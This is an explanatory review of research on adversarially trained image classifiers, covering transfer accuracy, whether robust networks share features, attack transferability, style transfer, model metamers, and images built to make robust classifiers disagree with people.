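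With fixed features, the best robust network beat the best standard one on 11 of the 12 datasets. Accuracy rose from 81.3% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.1% to 81.1% on CIFAR-100. When the whole network was fine-tuned, the robust networks did better on ten datasets, but the largest gain was about three points. The comparison slightly favours the robust networks, because Salman and colleagues tried several training budgets for them and reported the best result. That could explain some of the smallest gains, but not the 14- and 21-point gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

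The robust networks did better on new tasks despite being worse at the original one. For the most accurate of six architectures, adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 3 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 77.4% to 66.1% but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy after transfer from 97.8% to 98.7%. For the least accurate, it lowered ImageNet accuracy from 61.0% to 41.0% but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.6% to 96.0%. Among networks trained with the same budget, however, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better. Clean accuracy and robustness therefore each partly indicate how reusable the features are.

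When Salman and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the width of ResNet-50, transfer accuracy kept rising for adversarially trained networks but levelled off or fell for standard ones. This is some evidence that a wider network can use its extra capacity to learn more reusable features if the training objective rules out fragile ones, although the comparison included only three widths.

More robustness wasn't always better. The best training budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most of the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suggest that the best budget depends on how fine the differences between classes are. Suppose two classes differ only in one pixel's brightness, by less than the training budget. A standard network can tell them apart, but a network that has learned to ignore changes of that size can't.

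To test this, they shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32×32 pixels and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. Transfer accuracy then varied with training budget on every dataset much as it did on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The explanation is plausible, although image resolution is only a rough measure of how fine the relevant features are. In any case, the network with the highest robustness score can have the best features for one task but not for another.

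### Whether robust networks converge on the same features

If robustness rules out most fragile features, networks of different designs may have to learn similar robust features. Checking this is difficult because two networks can respond similarly to the same photographs for different reasons. Haydn Jones gives the example, in the blog post *a better index of similarity*, of one network that detects cats' ears and another that detects cats' tails. Most photographs of cats contain both, so a standard similarity measure will rate the networks as nearly identical.

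Representation inversion separates the two features. If the starting image is a toucan and the target is a cat, inverting the tail-detecting network should produce a toucan with a cat's tail, which the tail detector responds to but the ear detector doesn't. Jones compared nine ImageNet architectures using linear centred kernel alignment, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely two networks' activity varies together across images. Average similarity was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on inverted images, so most of the apparent similarity between standard networks comes from features that occur together in photographs.

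Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, found that networks' similarity to each other on inverted images rose with robustness. They concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations, whatever their architecture. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, independently developed much the same measure and applied it to two ResNets and two VGGs trained on CIFAR-10. The ResNets were similar to each other under both standard and adversarial training, but ResNets and VGGs converged only under adversarial training.

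Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich retested the idea in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, using four similarity measures and three datasets. On inverted images, similarity rose with robustness in every case. On ordinary images, all four measures rose with robustness for ImageNet, but only one clearly rose for CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. That measure compares which images have the most similar representations in each network.

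Agreement between the networks' predictions on ordinary images fell as robustness rose. Some of the drop is expected, because adversarial training lowers accuracy on those images and so gives networks more chances to make different mistakes. But when Klabunde and colleagues replaced the output layers of robust ImageNet networks and retrained only those layers, the new versions agreed more often than the originals, even though they were less accurate. Robust networks can therefore have similar representations but weight them differently in the output layer, and a robustness score depends on both the representations and the weighting.

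#### Attacks that carry over

If an attack designed on one network makes another network choose the same wrong class, the two probably use some of the same patterns in the same way. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compares 69 architectures by how well attacks transfer between them. Changing the architecture affected similarity more than changing the random starting weights or training settings did.

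Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, designed attacks on ResNet-50s that had received different amounts of adversarial training, then tried those attacks on other networks. Each attack was meant to make the network choose a particular wrong class and could change pixels by up to 16/255. The table shows how often the other network chose that class when the attack was designed on a standard ResNet-50 and on two ResNet-50s adversarially trained with small ℓ2 budgets.

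| Attacked network | From a standard ResNet-50 | From one trained at 0.1 | From one trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.9% | 52.5% | 47.2% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

CLIP learned to match images with captions and never trained on ImageNet's labels, so its vulnerability to these attacks is particularly good evidence of shared features.

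In a second experiment, Springer and colleagues altered images to match a target's representation in the ResNet-50, then checked whether their representation in another network had also moved towards the target's. For VGG-16, the cosine similarity between the two representations was 0.33 when the ResNet-50 had standard training, 0.53 when it was trained at 0.1, and 0.33 when it was trained at 5. The other networks showed a similar rise and fall. Springer and colleagues suggest that very robust networks ignore many of the features that undefended networks use.

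That may be right, but the attack had a fixed budget, and a very robust network's representation is hard to change. A change of 16/255 to every pixel of a 224×224 image has an ℓ2 length of about 24. This is several times the largest training budget, but Engstrom and colleagues needed changes far beyond the training budget to match a robust representation closely. The attack may have failed on the very robust source network, leaving little to transfer. Jones and colleagues set no such limit on their inverted images, which may be why they found that similarity kept rising.

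In a broader comparison, *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found that attacks transfer strongly between robust networks. The researchers adversarially trained 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, and tested transfer on a subset of them at 16/255. Adversarially trained targets kept 48.1% accuracy against attacks designed on standard networks, but only 13.2% against those designed on other adversarially trained networks. Standard targets kept 32.9% and 26.6%, respectively.

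Awad and colleagues attribute this to robust features that the networks share. People may share some of these features too, since attacks on robust networks also fool people more easily, and a perturbation that fools people should affect any competent classifier. So the result supports the view that robust networks share some features, but not that they all learn the same ones.

### Equal scores from different features

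Robust accuracy measures whether attacks succeed, not which features they change. Suppose two networks each classify an image by adding evidence from the object's shape and its fine texture, and the correct class leads by the same margin in both.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Shape: contribution to the margin | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Shape: most that an attacker can subtract | 0.10 | 0.02 |
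| Texture: contribution to the margin | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Texture: most that an attacker can subtract | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Margin after the attack | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The attack fools both networks at the same minimum budget. Yet shape supplies 90% of the evidence in network A and 20% in network B, so if the texture disappeared, A would keep most of its margin and B would lose most of it. A feature that contributes little on ordinary images can therefore make a network fragile if an attacker can make that feature much stronger than usual.

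Undefended networks often score near zero, and such scores are even less informative because the transfer results suggest that different designs rely on different patterns. Overfitting and interference between stored features can also lower the score without changing which features predict the label.

#### VGG, ResNet and style transfer

Neural style transfer gives a real example of two networks with similar robustness but very different features. This method redraws one picture in the style of another by adjusting pixels until a network's features match the content of the first picture and the style of the second. VGG networks work well for this, while standard ResNets work badly, even though ResNets are usually better classifiers.

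Reiichiro Nakano proposed an explanation based on the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which VGG learned less than the other architectures tested from the non-robust features in images attacked on a ResNet-50. If VGG makes less use of such features, matching its features should change the picture in ways that people recognise. Nakano therefore replaced the standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one and changed nothing else. The pictures were much better and came close to VGG's, though with more visible artefacts.

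The experiment shows that adversarial training can fix the ResNet, but it doesn't explain why VGG works without it. The relabelled images contained a ResNet's non-robust features, and VGG may learn few of those but many others. Nakano found no evidence that VGG is unusually robust, and some evidence that AlexNet is more robust than VGG. VGG did well in the 2018 ranking by Su and colleagues, but Engstrom and colleagues say in their reply to Nakano that neither VGG nor AlexNet is much more robust than a ResNet. A difference in overall robustness therefore probably doesn't explain the pictures.

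Engstrom and colleagues looked at individual layers instead. They first found that the network used to match content hardly matters, since even a standard ResNet works there. What matters is the network used to match style, and usually only its early layers take part. They then measured

R(f) = (average largest change that a small attack causes in layer f) / (average difference in layer f between two random images).

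A lower value means a more robust layer. The early layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet-50, and AlexNet was good at style transfer too. When Engstrom and colleagues matched style using one layer at a time, the more robust layers gave better results. The last layer of the robust ResNet worked on its own, but the late layers of VGG and AlexNet did not.

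This explanation fits better than Nakano's, because VGG can have robust early features and still be easy to fool through its later layers. Robust accuracy measures only the final answer, so it doesn't show whether the early features are robust. The evidence is limited to a few networks and pictures judged by eye. Robust layers may also not be necessary, since Mordvintsev and colleagues had already made other architectures work by shifting and rotating the image during the optimisation and adjusting its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels.

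### Whether people recognise what the network treats as the same

Feature visualisations can look convincing without showing that a network's features resemble a person's. In a stricter test, people classify images that a network can't distinguish from a given photograph. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated such images, called model metamers, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

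1. Record the network's activity at one stage of processing for a photograph.
2. Start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the activity at that stage is nearly the same. All later stages then match too, including the network's answer.
3. Ask people to assign the resulting image to one of 16 categories.

If people and the network are insensitive to the same differences between images, people should put the metamer in the same category as the photograph. People recognised metamers from the early stages of ten networks without adversarial training, but did little better than guessing on metamers from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. Neither training without labels nor training designed to make networks rely less on texture solved the problem.

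Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, although those from late stages were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size didn't help in the same way. Favouring smooth images while generating a standard network's metamers helped somewhat, but less than adversarial training. These experiments are much stronger evidence than example pictures that adversarial training makes representations more human-like.

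They also show why a robustness score is a poor measure of that improvement. Across 26 visual networks, robustness correlated with the recognisability of late-stage metamers at 0.73, but most of this came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant, though with so few networks the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6.

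Two modified AlexNets are a more direct counterexample. LowpassAlexNet blurs its feature maps before shrinking them, while VOneAlexNet starts with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex and adds noise during training. Feather and colleagues found the two equally robust to adversarial examples, but people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers far more often.

The two tests detect opposite failures. An adversarial example shows that a network is too sensitive, because its answer changes when a person sees no difference. An unrecognisable metamer shows that it isn't sensitive enough, because its activity stays the same when a person can no longer recognise the object. Adversarial training directly penalises only excessive sensitivity. It may also reduce the other failure, but its objective doesn't require it to.

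People and other networks usually recognised the same metamers, and networks recognised each other's metamers more often after adversarial training. Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes some quirks of individual networks. This agrees with the evidence that robust networks share more features.

Experiments on brains also favour adversarially trained networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reviews earlier work in which images designed to control such networks also influenced people's judgments and activity in the visual cortex of other primates. Prince and colleagues (2026) achieved stronger control of neural activity with adversarially trained networks than with non-robust ones. An image can have these effects even if a network and a brain share only some of the relevant features, so successful control doesn't show that their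 category boundaries match.

### Images designed to split robust classifiers

Reznik and colleagues tested category boundaries directly in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used four ImageNet classifiers, all trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. For each pair, they searched for images that one classifier would confidently put in class A and the other in class B.

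An image generator called BigGAN produced the images, so they contained object-like forms and not just noise. The search adjusted 128 numbers that control the generator's output and two that control the mix of the classes. It minimised

−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers assign. This is low only when both are confident in their different answers. With six pairs of classifiers, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination, the set contained 1,008 images. The eight classes included golden retriever, lion, race car and container ship.

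The study included sixty people after quality checks. For each of 168 images, they chose between the two classes and reported how certain they were. Every image received ten judgments. The table compares each classifier's robustness with how often its answer matched an individual person's on the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Agreement with people |
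|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |

People's choices matched the majority judgment of the others who saw the same image 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images weren't simply too ambiguous. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the classifiers matched their judgments 48.0% to 52.6% of the time.

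The design guaranteed an average agreement rate near 50%, because the two classifiers in a pair always disagree and a person must choose one of their answers. The four rates average exactly 50%. The informative result is that no classifier did clearly better than its rivals. A simulation by Reznik and colleagues showed that a classifier with human-like boundaries could have scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the same images. Swin-L's robust accuracy was 20 points higher than ResNet-101's, but people chose its answers no more often.

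Agreement was a little higher on a measure that takes confidence into account. On this measure, which runs from −1 to 1, ResNet-101 scored 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15, both significantly above zero. The two transformers scored lower, and their scores were not significant.

Reznik and colleagues chose the images to expose disagreement, so these figures don't estimate how often the classifiers would disagree with people about ordinary photographs. Agreement was higher on images designed to split other classifiers, where the four matched people's choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. On those images ResNet-101, the least robust, matched people significantly more often than Swin-L, the most robust. Some of the failures on the original images were evidently specific to the classifiers the search had targeted.

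To check whether anything more general remained, Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench that had not been used to make the images. On average, these agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Pairs of the 17 classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, which is further evidence against the idea that robust networks all converge on the same way of classifying images.

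Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only near its training images. The generated images lie farther away, where the training objective does not directly determine the boundary between a lion and a golden retriever. Two networks can therefore be equally robust near photographs but classify other images differently. People still classified most of the generated images consistently, so their categories extend further from the photographs than the ones the networks learned.

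Across the 17 classifiers, Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between agreement with people and parameter count, clean accuracy or robust accuracy under PGD (estimates ranged from −0.31 to 0.15). With so few classifiers, only a correlation of about 0.5 or more would have been statistically significant. The classifiers also all came from near the top of the leaderboard, so their scores covered a narrow range. A weak correlation could therefore exist, particularly across a wider range of robustness.

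The study also included no undefended classifiers, so it doesn't measure whether adversarial training brought these networks closer to people. Golan and colleagues had earlier made that comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They designed images that a robust network and a standard one would classify differently, and people tended to agree with the robust network.
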